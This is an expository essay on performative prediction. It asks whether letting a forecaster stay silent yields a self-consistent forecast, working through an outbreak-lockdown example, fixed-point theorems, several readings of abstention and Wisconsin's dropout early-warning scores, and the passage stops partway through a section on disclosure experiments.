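# Does allowing a forecaster to abstain restore a self-consistent forecast?

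## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and cases where none can come true

A public forecast can make the event it is about more or less likely, because some people who read the forecast act on it. Economists and computer scientists call this effect performativity. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also be self-negating, as when a traffic service announces that a route is quiet and so many drivers switch to it that it fills up. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023).

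Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. Any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that falsified it. A forecaster who anticipated this could adjust her number in advance, but people would react to the adjusted number as well, and so on without end. Two papers published in 1954 gave a formal reply that covers many cases, but not all. In some situations, publishing any number makes that number wrong. An obvious remedy is to let the forecaster publish nothing and to count her silence as another possible report. Whether that helps depends on how people respond to her silence.

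### The reaction function

The forecast concerns an event that either happens or does not, such as a large disease outbreak, and people expect the forecaster to speak about it. Her report is whatever she puts out. At first, the report is a number p between 0 and 1, the probability she announces. The reaction function g gives the probability g(p) that the event happens once p is public. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a study of forecasts that feed into policy, uses "reaction function" for the decision-maker's response, but here g covers the whole chain from the announcement, through what people do about it, to the chance of the event.

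A forecast p is self-consistent if g(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of g. Such a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose an outbreak would have probability 0.6 without an announcement, and announcing 0.3 keeps just enough people at home to lower the probability to 0.3. The announcement halves the risk and is still accurate, since an outbreak would follow about three in ten such announcements.

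Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which stay with the forecaster and have no effect on events, from public forecasts, which can alter them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, gives an example in which the two differ. A forecaster announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing for certain that the actual share will be half of what she announces. She privately predicts seven sixteenths, which comes true, so her public forecast is wrong. A correct public forecast would still be possible if the halving held for every announcement, because an announcement of zero would come true. In terms of g, once she has announced p, her correct private forecast is g(p). If p is self-consistent, she can announce what she privately expects after accounting for the announcement's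 effect.

### Why a continuous reaction always leaves a number that comes true

Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity. A published forecast changes the price suppliers expect, which changes how much they bring to market and so the price itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is 12 − P/2 when the forecaster announces P. If she announces 10, suppliers produce too much and the price is 7. If she announces 8, the price is 12 − 4 = 8, and the forecast comes true.

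Their theorem shows that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous and bounded. A reaction is continuous if a small enough change in the announced number makes only a small change in the outcome, and bounded if the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Herbert Simon reached the same result for elections in a separate 1954 paper. He was concerned that voters might rally to the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (the underdog effect). According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Both proofs rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function mapping a line segment, a disc or a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

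Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's argument for a single probability as a drawing. The announced p runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting g(p) runs up the side, so the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right consists of the points where g(p) = p. The curve of g starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because g(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on the right edge at or below it, because g(1) cannot be more than 1. If g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that the curve meets the diagonal somewhere, and the p at that point is self-consistent.

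The boundedness condition matters for prices, which, unlike probabilities, need not be bounded. For example, if the price always came out one unit above the announced price, the reaction would be continuous, but no announcement would ever come true.

Under the theorem's conditions, a self-consistent forecast exists whether or not a forecaster can reach it by trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as a claim about trial and error, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). Buck had argued that correct public prediction is possible provided that a series of forecasts, each adjusted for the reaction to the one before, converges. In the price example, with the rule 12 − P/2, a forecaster who starts at 10 and always announces the last outcome goes through 10, 7, 8.5 and 7.75, and approaches 8. If suppliers react twice as strongly, so that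 the price comes out at 16 − P, her forecasts alternate between 10 and 6 forever. Yet 8 is still self-consistent, and she could have announced it on the first day if she had known how suppliers would react.

That condition is hard to meet. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe her, so a self-consistent forecast may exist without anyone learning what it is. Perdomo similarly objects that the 1954 proofs establish that the forecast exists but not how to find it. Even its existence is less certain than the theorem suggests. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Critics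 have also objected to Simon's use of continuous quantities.

### The outbreak example

The following case gives the forecaster all the knowledge she could want and takes away only the continuity. A public health authority locks down if the probability of a large outbreak is 0.5 or more. With a lockdown, the outbreak has probability 0.2. Without one, it has probability 0.8. The authority takes its probability from an official forecaster and believes her, and she knows the authority's rule and both of the resulting probabilities. The reaction function therefore has two flat pieces:

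g(p) = 0.8 if p is below 0.5
g(p) = 0.2 if p is 0.5 or more

| Announced p | What the authority does | Probability of an outbreak, g(p) | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no lockdown | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | no lockdown | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.49 | no lockdown | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | lockdown | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | lockdown | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | lockdown | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The forecasts missing from the table aren't self-consistent either. If p is below 0.5, the outbreak has probability 0.8, so the forecast is too low by 0.8 − p, which is always more than 0.3. If p is 0.5 or more, the outbreak has probability 0.2, so the forecast is too high by p − 0.2, which is at least 0.3.

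In Simon's square, the line for g stays at 0.8 until the halfway mark, then drops to 0.2, and the diagonal passes through the gap. A jump does not always rule out a self-consistent forecast. If the authority locked down at any forecast of 0.1 or more, a forecast of 0.2 would bring on the lockdown and come true. If it locked down only at 0.9 or more, a forecast of 0.8 would bring on no lockdown and come true. With these two outbreak probabilities, there is no self-consistent forecast exactly when the threshold is above 0.2 and no higher than 0.8. In that range, a forecast of 0.8 brings on a lockdown that lowers the risk to 0.2, while a forecast of 0.2 brings on no lockdown and leaves the risk at 0.8.

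The direction of the jump matters too. In a bank run, the standard example of self-fulfilling expectations, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. Suppose depositors stay calm when the announced probability of failure is below 0.5, and the bank then fails with probability 0.2. At 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw and it fails with probability 0.8. This reaction also jumps at 0.5, yet it has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.2 and 0.8. Continuity guarantees a self-consistent forecast but is not required for one.

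*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning and shares its main title with the 2023 survey, gives a more extreme example than the outbreak. The forecast is again a number between 0 and 1. If it is 1/2 or more, the outcome is certain to be 0, and if it is less than 1/2, the outcome is certain to be 1. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if it remains the best one for the outcomes it brings about, and here no forecast is stable. A forecaster who keeps refitting her number to the latest outcome alternates forever between 1 and 0. In the outbreak example, she would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2.

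Perdomo and colleagues also ask which forecast has the smallest expected squared error once its own influence counts. In their example the answer is 1/2, which is never right. The same happens in the outbreak example if the forecaster's score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, counting an outbreak as 1 and no outbreak as 0. Her expected score is 0.16 + (p − g(p))², because an outbreak chance of either 0.8 or 0.2 adds an unavoidable 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The error in the table is smallest at p = 0.5, where the score is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A forecaster who wanted only the best score would therefore announce 0.5, knowing that the chance of an outbreak was then 0.2. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, a forecaster under quadratic loss who knows the reaction function for certain does best to correct for it in full, and her forecast is unbiased. The outbreak forecaster also knows the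 reaction function for certain, but she cannot correct for it in full because no forecast matches the chance of an outbreak it produces.

Cut-offs like the authority's are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose probability of disease exceeds a fixed threshold, so that the chance of the outcome jumps there. Another of their papers, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that public schools often assign extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cut-off, and that in Wisconsin the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cut-off. As with the authority's threshold, whether such a jump rules out every self-consistent forecast depends on where it falls.

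### Silence as one more report

The proposal is to let the forecaster either report a probability p from 0 to 1 or stay silent, written ∅. Silence, or abstention, means that people expected her to report and can see that she did not. For example, if a weekly bulletin that has always carried an outbreak probability comes out without one, the authority notices. Silence therefore differs from a private forecast, which has no effect because it never reaches anyone.

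Abstaining is appealing because every number she could give the authority is off by 0.3 or more, whereas if she gives no number, she makes no claim about the outbreak that could turn out wrong. Silence may therefore seem to be a self-consistent report when no number is, although that phrase can mean several different things when there is no p to compare with the outcome.

Even when the bulletin is blank, the authority must decide whether to lock down. If it locks down, the probability of an outbreak is 0.2; if it does not, the probability is 0.8. The probability of an outbreak after silence, s, therefore depends on how the authority responds. An authority that knows its forecaster well may also consider why she left the number out and base its decision on that.

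## Four senses in which silence could be self-consistent

When the forecaster publishes a number p, the single condition g(p) = p gives four results. Over many such announcements, the event happens about as often as she forecast. Her announcement is true. Anyone who believes it ends up with an accurate probability. And if she reconsiders after publishing, she has no reason to change the number. When she abstains, there is no p to put into the equation, so her silence can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

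*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with the same gap. Its system only predicts, and it releases either a probability or, when it withholds its answer, a "noprediction" symbol. A released probability p has to match what the system predicts after allowing for the effect of releasing p, which is the condition g(p) = p. The condition does not cover the symbol. When no probability satisfies it, the system may release one with roughly the smallest mismatch. For the outbreak, that probability is 0.5, which is 0.3 too high.

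To test silence on the outbreak example, we need to know what the authority does when the bulletin is blank. Suppose for now that the law allows a lockdown only if the published forecast is 0.5 or more. The authority then does nothing after a blank bulletin, and the probability after silence, s, is 0.8. If the law instead required a lockdown whenever the bulletin was blank, s would be 0.2.

### Unfalsified: silence asserts nothing

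A report is unfalsified if the event's probability after the report is one that the report allows. A published p allows only p, so the condition for numbers is again g(p) = p. Silence allows every probability from 0 to 1, because the forecaster has asserted nothing, so it is unfalsified whatever the value of s. The blank bulletin is unfalsified whether the outbreak then has probability 0.8 or 0.2.

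On this reading, the remedy works trivially. Silence is always available and always counts as self-consistent, regardless of how people respond to it. Every reaction function, even one with abrupt jumps, therefore has at least one self-consistent report.

Even so, the result rests on a convention. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, studies forecasters who report a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single probability. The weakest test in the paper is whether the reported set contains the probability that results from the report. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes. The empty set, which Heitzig suggests reading as a refusal to answer, never passes because it has no members. A blank bulletin resembles both, and the outbreak example gives no reason to prefer treating it like the full range, as the unfalsified reading does.

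Common practice in machine learning is closer to the lenient choice. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) deals with programs that sort cases into categories and may decline some. When a program declines a case, its score is an asterisk, so the abstention counts as neither a success nor an error.

A forecaster who never speaks is therefore never wrong. She abstains on the outbreak, on the bank, and even on tomorrow's weather, which no forecast can change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a language model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, provided that "I don't know" does not count as one. The model still fails at its basic task of reproducing the distribution of the text it learned from.

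A fixed penalty c for silence might deter a forecaster from always staying silent, but if published numbers are scored by squared error, no value of c separates the event that she cannot forecast correctly from one that she can. In the outbreak example, her best number is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, so she stays silent if c is below 0.25. The outcome of a fair coin toss doesn't depend on what she announces, but her honest forecast of 0.5 has the same squared error, so she stays silent about the coin too. If c is above 0.25, she publishes a number for both, including the outbreak number that she knows to be wrong.

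The unfalsified reading still has some merit. It corresponds to a duty that forecasters can reasonably accept, never to publish a number they know to be wrong, and in the outbreak example they can keep that duty only by staying silent. But silence leaves the outbreak at 0.8, whereas a false forecast of 0.8 would bring it down to 0.2.

Bengio and colleagues run into this difficulty when they define harm. They measure a predictor's danger by how much it raises the probability of a harmful event compared with a policy of always abstaining, so an always-silent system has zero excess risk by definition. They note that this comparison assumes abstaining is the cautious option. Cases where abstaining carries its own risk need separate analysis, they add, and the outbreak is one of those cases.

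### Declared meaning: silence stands for a sentence

Silence by itself asserts nothing, but the forecaster can give it content by announcing beforehand what a blank bulletin will mean. Silence is then self-consistent if the announced sentence is true when she stays silent, which depends on the sentence she chooses.

Suppose the forecaster declares that a blank means "any number I published would be wrong", or g(p) ≠ p for every p from 0 to 1. This is true in the outbreak example, where every number misses by at least 0.3. The declaration may well change how the authority responds to a blank, and so change the probability s, but the claim does not depend on s. It stays true whether the authority locks down or does nothing.

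Unlike bare silence, a blank with this meaning can be false. In the bank example, 0.2 and 0.8 are both self-consistent, so a forecaster who left the bulletin blank would be telling depositors something untrue. By Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem, a blank is also false for every event that responds continuously to her announcements, including events that do not respond at all, such as the weather. A forecaster who is always silent therefore makes false claims about nearly every event, although she had a perfect record when silence meant nothing.

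Yet the remedy still cannot fail, because either some number is self-consistent and she can publish it, or none is and her silence is true. A forecaster who knows g therefore always has a report that passes, whatever people do after the silence. The declared sentence does restrict when she may be silent. A reader who does not know the authority's rule also learns from it that the forecast would defeat itself, but not how likely the outbreak is.

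A blank bulletin more naturally suggests "I do not know the probability". A forecaster who knows both g and s cannot truthfully say this. Before she chooses a report, there is no single probability for her to know, because the probability depends on which report she makes. Once she has chosen silence, the probability is s, which she knows is 0.8 in the outbreak example. The sentence would be true if she were unsure how the authority treats a blank bulletin, but the authority could remove that uncertainty by telling her.

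She could also declare that a blank means "the probability is 0.8". If the authority accepts the blank as a published forecast, it will lock down, and the outbreak will have probability 0.2. The blank is then another way of writing 0.8, and it fails for the same reason that 0.8 does.

### Inferred belief: the audience ends up with the right probability

People who notice a blank bulletin will draw some conclusion from it, with or without a declaration. Let q be the probability they then assign to the outbreak. On the inferred-belief reading, silence is self-consistent if q = s, so that the probability they infer is correct even though they received no forecast.

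Under the law that requires a published number, s is 0.8, and whether silence passes the test depends on how the authority interprets it. The authority might assume that a forecaster with bad news would have published it, and settle on q = 0.2, which is wrong by 0.6. It might treat silence as a toss-up and settle on 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3, as far off as the best number she could have published. Or it might reason that it cannot lock down without a number, and that an outbreak without a lockdown has probability 0.8. Then q = s and the silence passes. The forecaster's action, g and s are the same in all three cases.

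In the successful case, the authority expects an outbreak but does nothing because the law prevents it from acting. If it could act on its belief, q would help determine s, and it is not obvious that any belief would be accurate.

This reading extends the original definition most directly. If people believe a published p, then q = p, and their belief is accurate exactly when g(p) = p. The reading also keeps the reason for wanting self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty. They argue that a reader could draw no useful conclusion from a report if the gap between it and the resulting probability could be large, but can rely on the report when making decisions if the gap is zero or small. A reader of a blank bulletin has only q to rely on, so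 the relevant gap is between q and s.

The audience may get q from a source other than the silence. In *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind* (2025), when a researcher abstains, her audience gathers new data and makes its own prediction, and the loss from abstaining is the mean squared error of that prediction. If the authority responded to the blank bulletin by commissioning a study and concluded that q = 0.6, the loss would be (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. A silence that passed the inferred-belief test would have zero loss. In the paper's model, abstaining doesn't change the quantity to predict, but in the outbreak example the probability may change with the forecaster's report.

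One may object that this makes the forecaster responsible for other people's inferences. An official who knows the law may believe 0.8 while a newspaper reader believes 0.2, so there is no single q to compare with s. But a published number has the same weakness, since people may disbelieve it. A forecaster who must allow for that must also allow for how people interpret silence.

The inferred-belief reading makes the question non-trivial, because whether allowing silence helps now depends on what the audience infers from it. However, this reading does not require the forecaster to be useful. If everyone already knows that a coin is fair, her silence about it leaves q = s = 0.5, so she passes without contributing anything.

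### Stable rule: would she stay silent again?

The stability that Perdomo and colleagues require of a published forecast can also be required of silence. The definition depends on the forecaster's rule, which determines her report from what she knows about g and the current probability of the event. Silence is stable if, once people have seen it and the probability has become s, she would again stay silent under the same rule. This assumes that a second bulletin would reach the authority in time, and that the authority would respond to a number in it as it would have to the same number in the first.

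The table applies four rules to three possible values of s. The middle value is for the case where an authority without a number takes partial measures, after which the outbreak has probability 0.5.

| Rule | Her next report if s = 0.2 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the true number | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Abstain only if no number is self-consistent | silence | silence | silence |
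| Abstain if the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.2 | silence | 0.8 |
| Abstain if the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 | silence | silence | silence |

A forecaster who always publishes the true probability cannot stay silent, because the event still has a probability, s, after silence, and she knows it. If s is 0.8, she publishes 0.8, enters the familiar alternation between 0.8 and 0.2, and never returns to silence.

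If she abstains only when no number is self-consistent, and otherwise publishes one that is, her silence is stable for every s, because her decision depends only on g and her silence does not change g. She abstains under the same condition that made the declared sentence "no number I could publish would hold" true, and here too the remedy always works.

The two remaining rules are versions of "too close to call". Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for testing language models. The instructions would state a confidence level t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability c, answering earns c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. On a yes-or-no question, abstaining therefore scores better on average whenever the probability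 of "yes" is strictly between 1 − t and t. That range is 0.25 to 0.75 when t is 0.75, and 0.1 to 0.9 when t is 0.9.

Their questions have answers that don't change, such as somebody's birthday, so abstaining does not affect the reason for abstaining. In the outbreak example it can. Suppose the forecaster uses the narrower band and first puts the probability at 0.5, because she does not yet know what the authority will do. She stays silent, the authority does nothing, and the probability becomes 0.8. That is outside the band, so her rule requires her to publish it, which starts the same alternation as before. Her silence is stable only if s falls inside the band. The wider band contains both 0.2 and 0.8, so it makes silence stable under either law, but only because she refuses to forecast anything short of a near certainty.

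Stability is therefore easy to obtain if any rule is allowed, since a forecaster whose rule is never to speak is stable. This reading is informative only for rules that require her to speak in some circumstances, especially rules that refer to the current probability, because her silence can change that probability. It is useful because it tests whether her reason for staying silent still holds afterward. If an official asks her the day after the blank bulletin why there was no number, "nothing I could publish would hold" is still a good answer, but "it was too close to call" may not be.

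### A truth that publication would falsify

After the blank bulletin, the forecaster knows that the outbreak has probability 0.8, and the authority would want to know this. But the figure is correct only while she withholds it, because if she publishes it, the authority locks down and the probability is 0.2.

Whenever no number is self-consistent, a forecaster who knows what follows her silence holds a correct probability that publication would make incorrect. The probability given her silence, s, is a number between 0 and 1, so if g(p) ≠ p for every such number, then g(s) ≠ s. For example, if the law required a lockdown after a blank bulletin, s would be 0.2, but publishing 0.2 would end the lockdown and raise the probability to 0.8.

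Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a similar example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and many infections follow if and only if they do not impose it. Boeken and colleagues count only self-consistent forecasts as correct, and this example has none. By their definition, 0.8 is an incorrect forecast for the outbreak, although it would be exactly right if nobody issued it.

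When a forecast depends on an action, being right about the actions that can still follow it is different from being right about those that cannot. The figure of 0.8 is the right probability of an outbreak without a lockdown, but publishing it guarantees a lockdown. By staying silent, the forecaster avoids saying anything false but withholds what she knows. Here, no report satisfies both a duty never to publish a wrong number and a duty to tell the authority the current probability.

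## Why silence fails when the audience reacts to the belief it forms

After the blank bulletin, the forecaster's figure of 0.8 stayed correct only because the law barred the authority from locking down without a published number. If the law dropped that requirement, the authority would lock down whenever it believed the probability of an outbreak was at least 0.5, whether it read that probability in the bulletin or inferred it from the blank. Locking down in response to an inferred probability would then change that probability.

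### Silence as another name for a number

On the inferred-belief reading, silence passes if the belief after silence, q, equals the probability after silence, s. Four premises together imply that it can pass only if some number was already self-consistent:

1. The audience notices the silence.
2. It then assigns a probability q to the event.
3. It reacts to q exactly as it would have reacted to a published q, so s = g(q).
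4. Its belief is right, so q = s.

If s = g(q) and q = s, then q = g(q). This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with the audience's belief in place of the announced number. Whenever silence leaves people with an accurate belief, the forecaster could have published that belief and it would have been accurate. If no number is self-consistent, people cannot hold an accurate belief after a silence, however much they know. The argument applies to both smooth reactions and reactions with jumps. It also holds whatever the forecaster meant by the blank. Even if she truthfully declared that a blank means "any number I published would be wrong", the authority still has to settle on a probability.

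In the outbreak example, an authority that takes the blank to mean 0.8 locks down, and the outbreak has probability 0.2. If it takes the blank to mean 0.2, it does nothing, and the outbreak has probability 0.8. Every other belief is wrong too, because g takes only those two values. The exception would be an authority that decides by chance when its belief is exactly 0.5, but that changes its fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, the authority misses by at least 0.3 whatever it believes, just as the forecaster did with published numbers.

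*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example much like the outbreak, in which a forecast above 0.5 triggers an intervention that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.25. The four premises lead to the same result, since believing 0.8 makes the probability 0.25 and believing 0.25 makes it 0.8.

Morgenstern's forecaster could never finish adjusting her number, because people would react to each adjustment. When the bulletin is blank, the authority keeps adjusting its own estimate instead. It reasons that the outbreak has probability 0.8 if it does nothing, which calls for a lockdown, but only 0.2 if it locks down, which doesn't.

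Knowing its own decision does not solve the authority's problem. If it knows that it will lock down, it believes 0.2, and by its own rule it should then not lock down. The problem arises because the rule depends on the probability of an outbreak with the authority's own response already included. An authority that asked how likely an outbreak would be without a lockdown would answer 0.8, lock down, and correctly believe 0.2. But it would then be acting on a conditional forecast instead of q, so the premise that it reacts to q would not hold.

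When self-consistent forecasts exist, the belief an audience forms from silence can prove correct, but the forecaster gives up her influence over which belief it forms. In the bank example, both 0.2 and 0.8 are self-consistent. If depositors take a blank as bad news, they believe 0.8, rush to withdraw, and turn out to be right. If they take it as a clerical delay, they believe 0.2, stay calm, and are also right. Publishing 0.2 would have kept them calm, provided they believed it. In the commodity example, where the price is 12 − P/2, only 8 is self-consistent, so after silence suppliers will be right only if they arrive at 8 without her help.

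### When nobody expected a report

Suppose the forecaster issues bulletins only occasionally, so the authority concludes nothing from a week without one. The forecaster is then in the same position as Grunberg and Modigliani's private forecaster.

The authority still believes something about the outbreak, perhaps from last year's figures or the newspapers, and acts on it. If it believes 0.3, it does nothing and the probability is 0.8. If it believes 0.7, it locks down and the probability is 0.2. The equation q = g(q) has no solution here, so the authority is wrong wherever its belief came from. The only difference is that the forecaster's silence did not cause the mistake.

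A forecaster who normally publishes every week cannot easily get into this position. Heitzig makes a related point about AI systems that only answer questions. One proposal for keeping such a system from influencing events is to ask it how likely an event is, assuming the asker never learns the answer. Heitzig objects that this assumption is false as soon as somebody asks, because the asker knew from the start that they would read the answer. Similarly, an authority that was waiting for a number can't return to the state of mind of one that expected nothing. An authority may also be unable to tell a withheld forecast from a week with nothing to report, in which case it forms the same belief in both situations.

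### When the audience keeps its earlier belief

An authority may notice that the forecaster abstained and draw no conclusion from it. Suppose it already put the probability of an outbreak at 0.4, because outbreaks had occurred in four of the last ten seasons, and its belief doesn't change. Since 0.4 is below its threshold for acting, it does nothing, and the probability s of an outbreak is then 0.8. The forecaster has said nothing false, but the authority's belief is off by 0.4.

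Her best number, 0.5, would have left the authority wrong by only 0.3 and triggered the lockdown. Here, silence protects the forecaster's record but makes the authority less accurate and public health worse. With an earlier belief of 0.6, the authority would lock down after the blank, and the outbreak would have probability 0.2. Its belief would again be wrong by 0.4, this time too high.

Heitzig treats a refusal to answer as a report with its own reaction, f(∅), here called s, and suggests reading it as a no-information baseline. That description suits an audience that keeps its earlier belief, but not one that asks why the forecaster refused, because that audience learns something from the refusal. If an authority knows that its forecaster publishes whenever a number would hold, it can infer from her silence that none would. If it also knows that the outbreak has probability 0.2 with a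 lockdown and 0.8 without, it can see that a belief of 0.4 is wrong whatever it does. It can keep that belief only if it doesn't know when she publishes or hasn't thought about it.

### Belief-triggered and publication-triggered reactions

A reaction is belief-triggered if the audience acts on the probability it believes, however it formed that belief. A reaction is publication-triggered if the audience acts only on a published number and follows a default when no number is published. The argument that silence is equivalent to publishing a number works only if the reaction is belief-triggered.

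Philosophers of science have disagreed about which kind to study. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues for studying reactions to belief and cites an example of Roger Buck's as a classic illustration. An economist forecasts an oversupply of wheat, growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, and the oversupply does not occur. Romanos, replying to Buck in 1973, proposed a rival definition that counts a prediction as reflexive if its wording or the way it circulated helped make it true or false.

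Harel objects with an invented case in which a prediction comes true without anyone needing to believe it. A scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in a given period, and the prediction would have been too high if it had stayed unpublished. Editors report on it because they expect readers to be interested, without considering whether it is true. Their reports raise the count to the predicted number. The prediction is reflexive by Romanos's definition, but Harel does not count it as self-fulfilling reactivity because no one acted on a belief in it. Harel considers Romanos's definition unsuited to studying how people react to what they believe, but does not call it wrong.

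Whether silence works depends on whether people react to the announcement or to the belief they form. Boeken describes a general recipe for a forecast that always defeats itself. Applied to the outbreak, it gives a probability of 0.2 if the forecaster announces exactly 0.8 and 0.8 if she announces anything else, so no announcement is correct. If she stays silent and people respond only to announcements, silence counts as "anything else", so s is 0.8 and whoever believes 0.8 is right. If people respond to what they believe, believing 0.8 has the same effect as hearing it, so s is 0.2 and the belief is wrong.

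When only publication triggers the reaction, the default determines s, and q has no influence on it. An accurate belief therefore exists for any reaction function, because people only need to work out what the default leads to. That belief is 0.8 under the law that forbids a lockdown without a published number, and 0.2 under the law that requires a lockdown after a blank.

Both laws force the authority to act against its own threshold. If the authority evades either law, belief triggers its reaction and no accurate belief remains.

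A published number might move people more than the same number held privately. An official who ignores a published 0.8 can expect to answer for it later. A depositor who reads 0.8 in the newspaper knows that other depositors have read it too, but one who infers 0.8 from the forecaster's silence cannot be sure that anyone else has done the same.

Real audiences probably mix the two kinds. Suppose the law still forbids a lockdown without a published number, but households also see the blank bulletin and stay at home if they believe the probability is 0.5 or more, which lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. Households that believe 0.6 then stay at home, and their belief is correct. The forecaster could not have accurately published 0.6, because publishing it would have triggered the lockdown and lowered the probability to 0.2.

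If household caution lowered the probability to 0.4 instead, no belief would be right. Households that believed 0.4 would go out as usual, and the probability would be 0.8. Silence can therefore leave people with an accurate belief even when they act on it, as long as their reaction doesn't lower the probability below the threshold at which they react.

### Wisconsin's early-warning scores

A school system in Wisconsin shows how strongly people may react to a published score. Farina and Perdomo write the jump in graduation at its cut-off as an inequality with a "much less than" sign. The original study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), reports a smaller and less certain effect than this suggests.

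Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system estimated each public middle school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, then drew a band of about 0.03 on either side of this score. It labeled students high risk if their whole band lay below a cut-off of 0.785 (a score below about 0.755), low risk if the whole band lay above it, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11% of students received the high-risk label each year.

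The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on how they responded.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a self-negating prophecy, because it should bring a student help that makes dropping out less likely. To test this, they compared students whose scores fell just above or just below the cutoff between two labels. These students have almost the same predicted risk, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. The researchers included only districts whose staff logged on to the system at least once a year.

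| Change of label | Students near the line | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both intervals include zero, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that the labels had no effect. The interval for the high-risk label excludes zero only if they lower the confidence level to 75%, which gives a range of 0.8 to 8.7 points.

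Read literally, Farina and Perdomo's inequality also implies, wrongly, that students above the cut-off graduate far less often than students below it. In the original study, nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The inequality makes sense only for students close to the cut-off, where the best estimate of the jump in graduation rates is under five percentage points.

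Even if the 4.8-point jump were real, it would leave few students without a self-consistent score. Suppose a student near the line would graduate with probability a under a moderate-risk label and a + 0.048 under a high-risk one. If a is below 0.707, a score of a + 0.048 is below 0.755, so it leads to the high-risk label and is correct. If a is 0.755 or a little more, a score of a leads to the moderate-risk label and is correct. No score is self-consistent if a is between 0.707 and 0.755, but the best available score is then wrong by at most 2.4 points, compared with 30 in the outbreak example.

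The scores had larger errors than that. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores around 0.35 and non-White students had scores closer to 0.6. Reactions to the labels can hardly explain gaps that large.

Suppose the department had left one student's entry blank. A counsellor who worked from the list of high-risk labels would have skipped that student, which is a publication-triggered reaction. A counsellor who knew about the student's absences and marks might have stepped in anyway, which is a belief-triggered reaction.

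Comparing students just above and just below the dividing line cannot fully separate a response to the label from a response to a belief about the student. Counsellors who looked at the scores would have had nearly the same belief about both students, so if they treated them differently, they were responding to the label. But counsellors who saw only the labels may have believed that the high-risk student was in much more danger, and in that case they were acting on a belief.

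### When the audience keeps misreading silence

The argument also assumes that the audience ends up with the right belief. Economists who study disclosure have a reason to expect this when the silent party has something to hide. Suppose that shops have quality grades from 1 to 4, equally common, and that each shop may display either its true grade or nothing. If customers assume that a shop without a grade is average, they expect 2.5. Shops with grades 3 and 4 then do better by displaying them, so only grades 1 and 2 remain hidden, with an average of 1.5. Once customers realise this, shops with grade 2 also gain by displaying theirs. Only shops with grade 1 then display nothing, and customers correctly take a missing grade to mean 1.

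Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this kind of reasoning in a laboratory experiment. Senders with private information chose whether to disclose it, and receivers then acted on what they had or had not learned. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed, to compare people's beliefs with their actions.

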